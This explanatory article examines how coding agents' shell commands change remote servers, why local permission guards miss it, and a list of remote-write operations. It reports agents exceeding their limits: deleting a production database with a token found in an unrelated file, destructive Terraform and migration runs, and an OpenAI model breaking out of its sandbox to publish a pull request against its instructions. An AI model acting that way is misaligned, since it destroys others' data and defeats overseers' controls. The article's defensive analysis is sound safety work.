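# Agent commands that change remote systems, and why local permission guards miss them

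## How an agent's command reaches another computer

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop. A developer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads files, edits them, runs the tests, checks the results and tries again. It usually runs in a terminal or code editor on the developer's own machine, where it can reach the developer's files and logins. It does much of its work through shell commands, which are lines of text such as `ls` or `npm test` that a program called a shell runs.

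The model only produces text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven agent systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the program around the model that assembles the prompt, runs the tools, applies the permission rules and feeds results back. A tool call is a structured request from the model to the harness that names a tool and its arguments, such as `bash` with the argument `npm test`. The harness runs the command, captures its output and adds it to the conversation. The model reads the output and makes its next call, and the cycle usually ends when it replies without a tool call.

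A harness can be very small. Mini-SWE-Agent, the simplest system in the study, needs roughly 100 lines of Python, with one loop and one tool, and passes each command straight to the operating system. Its self-reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. Most harnesses offer more than one tool. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built one with eight tools for working on a project. Seven have narrow jobs, such as reading a file or searching for text, so the effects of a call are roughly known in advance. The eighth, `bash`, lets the agent run nearly anything the developer could type. Fan and colleagues found that models with good shell skills worked effectively with `bash` alone and at much lower cost, which gives developers an incentive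 to keep the shell central.

### The guards on the developer's machine

A guard is any mechanism that can allow, hold or block an agent's action. The teaching slides in UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* reduce the subject to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because it offers all the common kinds of guard. Suppose the model calls `bash` with the command `git push origin feature`.

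Before a tool call, the harness first runs any hooks, which are scripts written by the user. A hook can deny the call, force a prompt or let the call skip the prompt. According to Anthropic, a hook that exits with code 2 stops the call before the harness evaluates any rule. If a hook approves the call, deny and ask rules still apply. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a guide for developers who build their own agents on the same software, gives the same order.

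The harness then compares the command text with a set of patterns called rules. An allow rule lets a matching command run without confirmation, an ask rule requires confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the command. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. For example, a deny rule for `aws *` overrides an allow rule for `aws s3 ls`. The harness also normally runs a built-in set of commands without asking because it treats them as read-only, including `ls`, `grep` and the read-only forms of git.

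If the rules don't decide a command, it goes to a model-based classifier or to a person, depending on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode the developer sees a prompt with the command, a short description and a choice between yes, no and usually "don't ask again". In auto mode a second language model checks the action against what the user asked for. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, this classifier by default allows ordinary pushes to the repository in use and blocks force pushes. When it blocks an action, the agent's model receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer is prompted again.

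Asking a person for approval used to be the norm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the switch to auto mode for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting or an availability limit prevents it. A developer who never changes the settings may therefore see few approval prompts, and perhaps none for a push.

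The last guard is the sandbox. The earlier guards act before a command starts, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits while the command runs. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists the default limits. A sandboxed command can write only inside the working directory, but it can read almost the whole disk, including the usual locations of cloud credentials and SSH keys. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each hostname against a list. The limits also apply to any process the command starts, so they hold even if `npm test` launches an unexpected program. Claude Code ships with the sandbox off. Developers who turn it on can choose to run sandboxed commands without permission prompts, on the theory that the sandbox's limits make the prompts unnecessary.

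Other products combine these parts differently. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses rules, hooks, a language-model reviewer and an operating-system sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues report that the reviewer handles commands that would otherwise need the user's approval, and that a timeout or garbled answer counts as a refusal. OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, has neither a classifier nor a sandbox. By default it allows everything inside the project and asks only about paths outside it, reads of `.env` files (where developers often keep passwords) and repeated identical calls. A `git push` from the project folder fits none of those exceptions, so it runs without a prompt. Pi, another open-source agent, runs its built-in tools unconditionally. Its developers argue in the documentation that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", which is a fair point,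 but users then have no boundary unless they install one. Five of the eleven systems provide no sandbox of their own.

### A git push, step by step

Git is the program most developers use to record the history of a project. Each recorded version is a commit, and a branch is a name that points to a commit. A remote is another copy of the repository, normally on a server such as GitHub, and `origin` is the usual name for the main one. The command `git push origin feature` sends the new commits on the local branch `feature` to that server, with a request to update its own `feature` branch to match.

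1. The shell starts git. The harness has the complete command text and can stop the command here. That text contains a program, a subcommand and two nicknames. It contains no address, no account name and none of the data that git is about to send.

2. Git looks up `origin` in the repository's configuration and finds an address. The lookup is local, so a guard that bothers to read the same configuration can learn the destination. This matters because identical text can lead to different servers on different machines, or on one machine before and after someone edits the configuration. Anthropic accounts for this in auto mode: the classifier trusts the remotes that existed when the session began and distrusts any that the agent adds or repoints later.

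3. Git connects and presents a stored credential, typically an SSH key or a token from the system's password store. The local machine can observe the connection and, with a proxy, the hostname. It can also see that a credential exists, but what the credential permits is a matter of records on the server. Some harnesses try to keep credentials away from commands. Gemini CLI, Google's agent, strips environment variables with names like TOKEN or SECRET before each command, as Barbaste and colleagues describe. That does nothing about a key in a file. The credential normally belongs to the developer, so the server sees the developer's account whether a person or an agent started git.

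4. The server lists its branches and the commit each one points to, and git works out what the server lacks. If the server's `feature` branch has commits that the local branch doesn't contain, git stops with an error, unless the command carries a force flag. Git then runs its own pre-push hook if the repository has one. (This is a feature of git and has nothing to do with the harness's hooks.) The script receives the destination address, the branch names and the old and new commits, so at this point the local machine can examine the exact change before it leaves. Few of the guards above look here, and the flag `--no-verify` skips the script.

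5. Git sends its request: move `feature` from this commit to that one, or create the branch if it is new. The missing objects, meaning commits, directory listings and file contents, travel with the request. Git knows all of this, but a proxy between git and the server sees only encrypted traffic. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox checks the hostname and, as Anthropic notes, does not decrypt what passes through. A force push takes the same route to the same host, and its request has the same form. Only the relation between the two commits differs. A guard can see more if git talks to it directly. In Claude Code on the web, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, git authenticates to a proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks the content of the exchange, for example that the push goes only to the configured branch, and then attaches the real token and forwards the request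 to GitHub.

6. The server accepts or refuses. It checks whether the account may write to the repository, applies any restrictions the owners have set, such as branch protection, and moves the branch or leaves it alone. The local machine takes no part in this decision. It learns the outcome from the server's reply, which git prints and the harness passes to the model. By then an accepted push has already changed the server.

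7. Other systems may react. Many teams configure their servers so that a push starts an automated build with tests, and on certain branches a deployment, which replaces the running version of a website or service. This happens on other machines, often after git has exited. The local machine can't observe any of it through the push itself, and someone who wants to know has to send the server a separate query. A local guard can at best guess beforehand. Auto mode's default permission for pushes, for instance, does not extend to side branches with names like `production` or `gh-pages`, which the classifier considers individually. That is a sensible guess, but it's still a guess from a name, and a team can attach a deployment to a branch with any name it likes.

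A local guard could examine some of these steps but in practice does not. The repository's configuration and the commits about to be sent are both on the local disk. A guard that decides from the command text alone uses neither, so it has only the information available at step 1. Reading local files cannot reveal the server's permissions or the automation behind it.

### Local effects, remote reads and remote writes

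The push has effects in more than one place, and it helps to have separate words for them.

A local effect is a change to the files, settings or processes of the machine where the command runs. A successful push normally has a minor local effect, because Git updates its local record of which commit `feature` points to on `origin`. If someone deletes that record, the next `git fetch` restores it, so a guard that monitored only the disk would detect a trivial edit.

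A remote read is a request that fetches information from another system and is not meant to change it, though even a plain request can leave a log entry or use up a quota on the server. The branch listing in step 4 is a remote read, and the command `git ls-remote origin` performs only that read.

A remote write is a request that changes the state of another system. In the push, this happens in step 6, when the branch moves. For judging risk, the effect also includes any build or deployment that follows, even though it wasn't part of git's request. Remote writes vary enormously in how much harm they do. Creating a new branch on a server does very little harm, while `git push origin --delete feature` uses the same program, credential and connection to remove a branch.

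These terms describe what a command does, and a single program can do all three. `git commit` normally has only a local effect. `git fetch` combines a remote read with a local effect, because it stores what it downloads. `git push` reads from the server, writes to it and then updates the local record of the remote branch. A rule that allows or denies `git` as a whole therefore can't distinguish commands that change the server from those that don't.

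Harness designers often classify tools by their local effects instead. In the harness that Fan and colleagues built, a tool counts as read-only if it doesn't modify the workspace or the harness's own state. By that test, the tool for fetching web pages is read-only, although it contacts another computer every time, and `bash` is not, even when the command is `ls`. The harness uses this definition to decide which tools may run at the same time, and it works for that purpose, but it doesn't cover changes to other computers. Two of the harness's three safety gates are also limited to local files. One rejects file paths outside the project, and the other blocks edits to files the agent has not yet read. Neither applies to a `git push`, so the decision is left to the third gate, a permission layer that sorts each action into allow, ask or deny.

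## Why local guards miss harm done on a server

A guard on the developer's machine often has enough information to judge a command that changes local files, since it can look at a file before `rm` removes it. When a command changes a server, most of the facts that determine the harm are on the server. Local guards miss this harm for five separate reasons, and several can apply to one short command.

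### The operation sits in the payload

Many command filters decide by the first word or two of a command. That works tolerably well for `rm`, which only deletes. It works badly for `curl`, a program that sends a web request and prints the reply. `curl` can fetch a weather forecast or delete a database, and the difference lies in its arguments and its payload, the data that the request carries to the server. Take this command:

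```
curl api.example.com/run -d @request.json
```

The command text shows a program, a destination and a file name, but the operation is inside `request.json`. If the agent rewrites that file and runs the same command again, the second request may do something different, and an allow rule that matched the command the first time will match it again.

Better parsing of the command line only partly helps. OpenCode, as Barbaste and colleagues describe it, parses each command with a real shell grammar. When the developer picks "always allow", it turns the approved command into a pattern, using a dictionary of about 130 entries that lists how many words identify an operation. For git the number is two, so approving one commit allows `git commit *`, and approving one push allows `git push *`, which also covers `git push origin --delete feature`. OpenCode has no list of dangerous commands that could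 catch that deletion. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of design decisions in these programs, attributes the trouble with permission layers more to how they read commands than to their rules. That seems right for local commands, but even a perfect reading of a remote command leaves a good deal out.

### The harm depends on data the server holds

Even if a filter parses the payload and finds a request to delete database `7f3a`, it can't determine whether `7f3a` is a scratch copy or the only record of ten thousand customers, because that information is on the server. Similarly, in SQL, the language of most databases, the same command `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expired = true` may remove no rows or ten million, depending on what the table contains.

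A guard could query the server first, but it would need a credential, knowledge of the server's API (the interface through which programs send requests to a service) and a way to interpret the answer. The answer can also go out of date. If a colleague points the live website at `7f3a` between the check and the deletion, the guard will have approved a deletion that has since become harmful.

### The credential supplies the power

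On a single machine, the operating system decides what a process may do based on the user account it runs under. A process that runs as one user can't normally delete another user's files. A remote server usually ignores the local account and checks the credential in the request. A developer with no administrator rights on a laptop may hold a token that can delete the company's databases. Even a command in a tightly restricted sandbox can do everything a token permits if it can send that token to the server.

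Suppose a settings file has two lines, `STAGING_KEY` and `PROD_KEY`. Staging is a copy of a system for testing, and production is the live version that customers use. A deployment command updates the test copy if it uses the first key and replaces the live service if it uses the second, even though the program and the sandbox are the same. The keys may be two random strings of equal length, so a guard can distinguish them only by the names that a developer gave them.

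Some sandboxes can hide credentials from the commands they run. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes settings that either make a credential file unreadable or mask it. With masking, the command receives a placeholder, and the sandbox's proxy inserts the real value into requests to approved hosts. Masking, which the handbook calls "a grant of use, not a redaction", prevents a command from copying the real credential elsewhere, but an approved host will still carry out any request the credential authorizes.

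### The local disk shows no change

Developers often check an agent's work by reading the diff, a list of the lines that changed in the project's files. A remote write may leave those files unchanged. Suppose an agent connects to a remote database and drops the `phone` column from the table of customers. `git diff` prints nothing, so a reviewer relying on it would conclude that the agent had changed nothing.

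Local undo fails for the same reason. If the developer restores yesterday's version of the project, the restored code will query a column that no longer exists in the database. The agent may have left a trace, such as a file containing the instruction to drop the column, but deleting that file does not restore the phone numbers.

### Scripts and server automation hide or delay the operation

The command `npm run clean` runs an entry in a configuration file. That entry may empty a build folder, or it may start a script that also empties a cloud storage account. A guard can read the file and trace what the entry runs, but this may involve several programs, and what some of them will do is not determined until they run. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists the "read-only" command that runs a program among the things permission layers misread. For example, the common command `find` lists files,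 but its `-exec` option runs any program the caller chooses on each one.

Automation on the server puts the operation even further from the command. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, lets administrators restrict access to an environment (one copy of a system, such as staging or production). Other team members then can't view its logs or configuration, but according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, they can still trigger deployments there with `git push`. An agent using one of their accounts can therefore change what runs in an environment whose settings it can't read.

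Delay is another problem, because a check made right after a command can give the wrong answer. In August 2026 a Railway customer complained that every way of deleting a certain disk reported success, yet the disk stayed in the list. Railway's support bot replied in the thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that one of the attempts had worked. By then Railway kept deleted disks for 48 hours, and the disk would stay in the list until that period ended. An agent that checked the list to verify its own command would have concluded that nothing had happened, and might well have tried a stronger one.

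### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which sells software for car-rental reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, kept its database on Railway. A coding agent deleted that database on 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day, and Abdelwahab, who works on developer relations at Railway, published Railway's account a few days later. The accounts differ on several points, but both give the same text for the request that deleted the database.

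According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a storage disk attached to a service, though nobody had asked for a deletion. It searched for a token it could use and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes.

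The agent then ran `curl` with three pieces of information:

- the address of Railway's API, on the host `backboard.railway.app`;
- a header containing the token;
- a payload with the instruction `mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`.

The payload is in GraphQL, a request format in which reads and writes normally go to the same address and the word `mutation` marks a write. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held production data. Crane says this took nine seconds.

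When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the volume's identifier was shared across environments. A language model's explanation of its own earlier action is weak evidence, since the model writes it to fit the question and has no reliable record of why it acted. Still, the mistake it describes is plausible. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is that volume in one environment, and the command to delete a volume removes "the volume and all its data". A reader who missed the distinction could easily expect the command to affect only one environment. Abdelwahab also describes an agent that treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

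This command was easy to read for a remote write. The agent used no script or payload file, and the operation's name appeared in the command in nearly plain English. The following table shows what four kinds of guard could have detected from the command if each had been switched on and able to examine the request.

| Guard | What it could observe | What it could not observe | What would have stopped the request |
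|---|---|---|---|
| Command filter | `curl`, the hostname and, if it searched the whole text, `mutation` and `volumeDelete` | Which environment the volume served, what the token permitted, whether Railway could undo the deletion | A rule that holds `volumeDelete`, or one that holds every `curl` command with a payload |
| File sandbox | The earlier read of the file with the token; no file change from the request itself | The content of the request and its effect on the server | A rule that denies reads of that particular file |
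| Domain allowlist | The hostname `backboard.railway.app` | The operation, the token and the volume, all inside encrypted traffic | A list without that host, which would also stop harmless requests to the same API |
| Human reader | The whole command, and the fact that the task concerned staging | The volume's environment, the token's reach and the lack of an undo, unless the reader looked them up | A refusal because nobody had asked for a deletion |

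The command contained the operation's name, `volumeDelete`, but the command filter could have caught it only if someone had thought to list that name in advance or had decided to hold web requests in general. A filter that allowed all `curl` commands would have let it through. The file sandbox could have stopped the agent only before it made the request, when it read the token. That would have required PocketOS to list the file as sensitive, and Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

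The domain allowlist had the least information to check, and a team that hosts its systems on Railway may have good reason to allow Railway's host.

A human reviewer has the best chance of catching the harmful command, mainly because a person can compare it with the task. But a developer who shared the agent's belief that this was a staging volume might still have approved it, because the identifier `3d2c42fb` doesn't show which environment the volume belongs to.

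### Cursor's settings

The public accounts don't establish which of these guards were on. Crane writes that Cursor's safeguards and his own project's rules failed together, but the rule he quotes is a written instruction to the model not to run destructive git commands unless the user asks. Such an instruction may influence what the model does, but it can't block a command the model issues, so it isn't a guard in the sense used here. Crane also cites Cursor's advertised "Destructive Guardrails", without saying which settings were active on the machine. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

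Cursor checks different things depending on its settings. A copy of its documentation from May 2026 describes a sandbox in which commands can read the whole file system, can write inside the workspace and by default have no network access. It also says that commands on the user's allowlist skip the sandbox and run immediately. But a Cursor employee had already said in the forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled* that the editor doesn't apply the allowlist in sandbox mode, because the sandbox is meant to replace it. In another thread, *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, staff explained that the list of permitted domains controls which hosts a running command can reach but doesn't affect whether the command needs approval. A developer could reasonably misunderstand either point and believe a check was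 happening when it wasn't.

The request reached Railway, so the command must have had network access. This could have happened because the session had no sandbox, the sandbox permitted Railway's host, a `curl` command was on the allowlist, or somebody approved a prompt. By August 2026 Cursor's documentation also described a "Run Everything" mode, in which every tool call runs automatically and the user accepts the risk. Without the session's settings and logs, outsiders can't tell whether a guard checked the request and wrongly allowed it or no guard checked it.

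### Two ways to delete a volume

When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard, the deletion was a soft delete, which kept the data recoverable for 48 hours, but a program that called `volumeDelete` through the API deleted the volume immediately, with no undo. Abdelwahab describes this difference, and a Railway employee confirmed it in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread begun by sungkhum, saying that the grace period had existed for some time but only for dashboard deletions. After the incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48 hours.

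Whether the deletion could be undone therefore depended on the route the request took. That rule was part of Railway's software and did not appear in the command. The API documentation warned that deletion was permanent, but someone who knew Railway mainly from its dashboard would have had good reason to think a mistaken deletion could be reversed.

On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer lost production data through the same call, as antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* on the company's forum. Two volumes were attached to one database at the same path, `/var/lib/postgresql/data`, and the database wouldn't start. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one of the volumes and picked the wrong one. The post mentions no agent, and a person could easily make this mistake because the path that would normally have identified the right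 disk was the same for both.

A Railway employee answered that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The company's staff therefore knew about the gap before the PocketOS incident. The case is also evidence against blaming agents alone. An agent may be more likely to make such a call unasked, but the server handled a careful person's mistake the same way.

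### Backups and recovery

Crane and Railway disagree most about what remained after the deletion. According to Crane, the backups were deleted too, because Railway stored them in the same volume, and the newest copy he could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

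Abdelwahab describes two kinds of backup. Some run on a schedule that the customer sets. Others are "disaster backups", which Railway keeps at another site for events such as hardware failure, whether or not the customer has configured anything. He says that the API call set off a cascading delete, which also deletes records that depend on the deleted one, and that this made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. By his account, the data still existed but was hidden from the customer.

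Railway's *Backups* supports Crane's reading, listing among its caveats that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". A customer had raised the problem before the incident, asking in tlonny's thread, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, how to avoid accidentally wiping production and losing the backups too. But Railway did get the data back, so a usable copy had survived somewhere. Both accounts can be true if the deletion put the ordinary backups beyond the customer's reach while Railway's staff could still get at a copy. Abdelwahab doesn't say which kind of backup the restored data came from.

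The reports also differ on how complete the recovery was. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data, and Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data "apparently in full". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* says only that Railway recovered a more recent backup, so data written between that backup and the deletion could still be missing.

Crane's thirty hours without an answer and Railway's thirty-minute recovery cover different periods. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that his team restored the data thirty minutes after he connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Crane agreed that Cooper acted fast once he found out. But Crane's original post says that he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and it quotes a reply from Cooper, so it is unclear why the contact that led to the recovery came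 so much later. Leib dates the news of the recovery to Sunday 26 April, while Tom's Hardware shows Crane's message dated 27 April, perhaps because of different time zones. On either date, PocketOS went about two days without its recent data.

The two sides moved somewhat closer on responsibility. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions on an old part of the API that lacked the delayed deletion. Crane blamed Railway and Cursor in his post, but later conceded, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that his company had made a mistake by keeping a production key on the computer. The two sides still disagree about the available token permissions. Crane says Railway had no narrower tokens, and Abdelwahab says it did.

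The good outcome doesn't change how a guard should have rated the request on 24 April. The documentation called the deletion permanent. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April had asked whether Railway held its own snapshot, and staff offered none. Even in May, after the PocketOS recovery, when muckenhammer-create (2026) asked about the same kind of snapshot in *Production Data Loss*, Railway answered that backups are opt-in and that deleted volumes have a 48-hour grace period. PocketOS recovered its data from a copy that it could neither see nor restore without Railway's help, and a guard can't sensibly treat such a copy as a way to undo the deletion.

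## Common operations that change remote systems

An agent can start thousands of operations on somebody else's computer, including Railway's `volumeDelete`. The table groups these operations into eight families by what they act on. For each family, it lists typical commands, their effect on the remote system and the usual way to recover from a mistake. The `gh` commands belong to GitHub's command-line program, and the `aws` commands belong to Amazon's cloud service.

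| Family | Typical commands | Remote effect | Usual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | `git push`, `git push --force`, `git push origin --delete feature`, `gh pr merge` | Adds commits, replaces a branch's history, removes a branch or combines two branches | Push the old commits again from a copy that still has them; reverse a merge with a new commit |
| General API writes | `curl -X POST`, `curl -X DELETE`, `gh api -X PATCH` | Creates, changes or deletes whatever the service stores | An opposite request or a trash folder, if the service has one |
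| Cloud infrastructure and deployment | `terraform apply`, `terraform destroy`, `kubectl delete`, `vercel --prod` | Creates, replaces or removes servers, disks and networks; changes the version that users get | Redeploy the previous version; rebuild servers from their configuration; restore data from a backup |
| Remote databases | `psql -c "DELETE ..."`, `prisma migrate deploy`, `prisma db push` | Changes the stored records or the structure of the tables | Restore a backup |
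| Publishing packages, images or snippets | `npm publish`, `docker push`, `gh gist create` | Gives other people something to download | Withdraw it or publish a corrected version; downloaded copies remain |
| Messages and issue comments | `gh issue comment`, `gh pr create`, a `curl` request to Slack | Puts text in front of people and often notifies them | Edit or delete the text; send a correction |
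| Permissions and secrets | `aws iam attach-role-policy`, `gh secret set` | Changes what people or programs can get into | Restore the old setting; replace any credential that leaked |
| Jobs and purchases | `sbatch`, `scancel`, `aws ec2 run-instances` | Starts or stops paid computing work, or buys something | Stop the job; run a cancelled job again; ask for a refund |

### How the families differ

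After a force push or a branch deletion in Git, the old commits normally stay on the server for a while, and in colleagues' copies for longer, so anyone who still has them can push them back. A merge, which brings one branch's changes into another, is harder to reverse once other people have built on the result.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic calls this action irreversible. Git can restore a deleted branch if someone kept a copy, but an agent that deletes by pattern can't tell whether anyone did, so it's sensible to assume beforehand that the deletion is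 permanent.

General API writes overlap with all the other families, because most online services have an API that `curl` can reach. The PocketOS deletion, for instance, was an API write that removed a cloud disk. Each web request has a method that by convention indicates its purpose, such as GET to read and DELETE to remove, but services don't have to follow the convention. GraphQL services generally accept both reads and deletions as POST requests. Recovery can fail because restoring a field requires its old value, which the agent may never have fetched.

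The harm from deleting a cloud resource depends largely on whether it held data. Terraform, a widely used program, reads files that describe the servers, disks and networks a team wants, and changes the cloud to match. It can't make some changes in place, so it deletes the existing resource and creates a new one. This does little harm if the resource is a web server that stores no data.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a case in which the resource held data. A developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent repeatedly edited the Terraform settings for a Cognito user pool, Amazon's store of an application's user accounts, and these edits recreated the pool or risked doing so. According to the developer, the first change destroyed existing users' data and a later one would have deleted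 the pool again. Terraform can rebuild a user pool from its description, but the new pool is empty.

Backups don't protect data if the same command deletes them. During a server move, Claude Code ran Terraform commands that deleted the production infrastructure and backups of Alexey Grigorev, founder of the education site DataTalks.Club. The data went back two and a half years, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), a summary the OECD marks as AI-generated.

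A program can reverse a database change until it commits it, but many command-line tools commit automatically after each statement. Undoing a committed change usually requires restoring a backup. The riskiest routine operation is a migration, a script that changes the structure of the tables. Anthropic's log includes attempts by agents to run migrations against a production database, but the company doesn't report the results.

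Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames the tools. Some database programs refuse to destroy data when no person is present to confirm, but their error messages include the flag that overrides the refusal, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to make the command succeed can easily add it and retry. In one case Madden cites, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables because the project's settings file pointed at the production database. Madden was writing on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools, to promote a version without those flags. The argument still seems right, since Madden also criticizes Prisma's own older tools.

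Publishing creates copies that the publisher doesn't control. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, restricts the removal of versions more than 72 hours old, partly because other projects may already depend on them. Even an earlier removal leaves the package on every machine that downloaded it. Posting a small snippet carries the same risk. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent constructed a command to share a script for debugging as a GitHub Gist, a web page for sharing code, although the user might have considered the script confidential. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agent published it.

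The important effect of a message is on its reader. Deleting a mistaken GitHub comment doesn't recall the notification emails GitHub has already sent, so a correction is often the best available remedy.

A permission change may do no harm until another person or program uses the new access, and restoring the old setting doesn't reveal whether anyone did. Leaked secrets raise a similar problem. According to Anthropic's log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to an internal compute cluster. Deleting the uploaded file wouldn't prove that nobody had copied the token. The usual remedy is to revoke the token, issue a new one, and update every program that used the old one. An agent can also lose a secret by overwriting it. GitHub never displays a stored secret again, so the value that `gh secret set` replaces is lost unless someone kept a copy elsewhere.

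Jobs on rented or shared machines cost money while they run, and stopping one doesn't refund the hours it has used. Cancelling the wrong job can be just as expensive, because the owner of a three-day calculation with no saved intermediate results must start again. One user in Anthropic's log told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, with no evidence that it belonged to the user.

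### What makes one case worse than another

Commands in every family range from ones that hardly matter to ones that do lasting damage. How serious a command is depends on whether its effect can be undone and by whom, who will see it, who owns the target, and whether it sets off something else.

Undoing a change may require someone other than the agent or its user. An agent that creates a branch can normally delete it with the same credential, but if it deletes a colleague's branch, the user may need the colleague's copy to restore it. PocketOS depended on Railway's staff to get its data back. Nobody can undo disclosing a confidential file to a stranger. Before letting a command run, a developer should therefore ask whether the agent or its user could undo it without help.

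The number of people who see a change matters because they may act on it before anyone reverses it. OpenAI disclosed on 20 July 2026 that one of its models had caused this problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for a pull request, which is a proposal to add code to a project on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got past the restrictions on outside access and opened pull request 287 on the public repository.

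OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already read it and used the method. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, another company's model, which had found the pull request and built on it. The harm came entirely from the disclosure, since an unmerged pull request is one of the mildest changes to a remote repository and takes seconds to close. Unlike in most of the other cases, the model that opened the pull request deliberately worked around a barrier, although it did so to follow instructions it had read.

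Agents can easily mistake who owns a resource because a credential often covers more than its user owns. Teams share repositories, clusters and cloud accounts, and the server will usually let any member change most of what they contain. Anthropic's list of common honest mistakes includes an agent taking a shared resource for a test resource, or someone else's branch for its own. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether agents exceed harmless requests. It treats a push to a feature branch as within bounds and a push to `main`, normally the branch that the whole team builds on, as out of scope. Auto mode's default rules make much the same distinction.

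Some remote writes trigger further changes that the person approving the command may not know about. A push can start a deployment. Deleting a customer's record may also delete the orders attached to it, and a new version of a package reaches every project that installs updates automatically.

A timer can hide the connection between an agent's action and a later remote change. Prisma's hosting service, still in public beta, creates a preview environment for a branch, with a test copy of the application and its own database (Prisma, 2026). The service deletes both after 48 hours without a push, unless someone has pinned the branch. Production branches are exempt. An agent that puts test data in a preview database and then moves on to other work has in effect scheduled that data for deletion.

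### The same command with two targets

The answers to these questions can change completely while the text of the command stays the same. Prisma's tools include a command that compares a project's migrations with its schema, the file that describes the tables the application expects:

```
prisma migrate diff --from-migrations ./migrations \
  --to-schema-datamodel schema.prisma --shadow-database-url "$DB_URL"
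```

The word `diff` suggests a harmless comparison. To make it, however, Prisma needs a scratch database in which to replay the migrations from the beginning. Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes this shadow database as temporary. Prisma usually creates and deletes it automatically, but some hosting companies don't allow that, so the developer supplies an address instead. As Madden explains, Prisma wipes whatever database it finds at that address at the start of every run, without asking. The variable `DB_URL` decides what that means:

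| Question | `DB_URL` points to a scratch database | `DB_URL` points to the live database |
|---|---|---|
| Who can undo it? | Nobody needs to | The owner, if there is a recent backup |
| Who will see it? | Nobody | Everyone who uses the site |
| Who owns the data? | Nobody; there is nothing worth keeping | The site's owner and its users |
| What does it set off? | Nothing | Failures in every program that needs the tables |

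In July 2026 an agent ran this command with the address of a live database in place of the shadow database's. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and repair the schema. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post, says that the reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then rebuilt the tables from the project's migrations, but those were out of date, so it did not recreate two tables that were missing from them.

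Within minutes, the agent noticed that it had destroyed the database and told the developer. Backups contained only part of the lost data. The developer found more of it in other sources, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* and its related entries report that most of the content was eventually recovered or rebuilt. All of this comes from one developer's account, though the mechanism is well documented.

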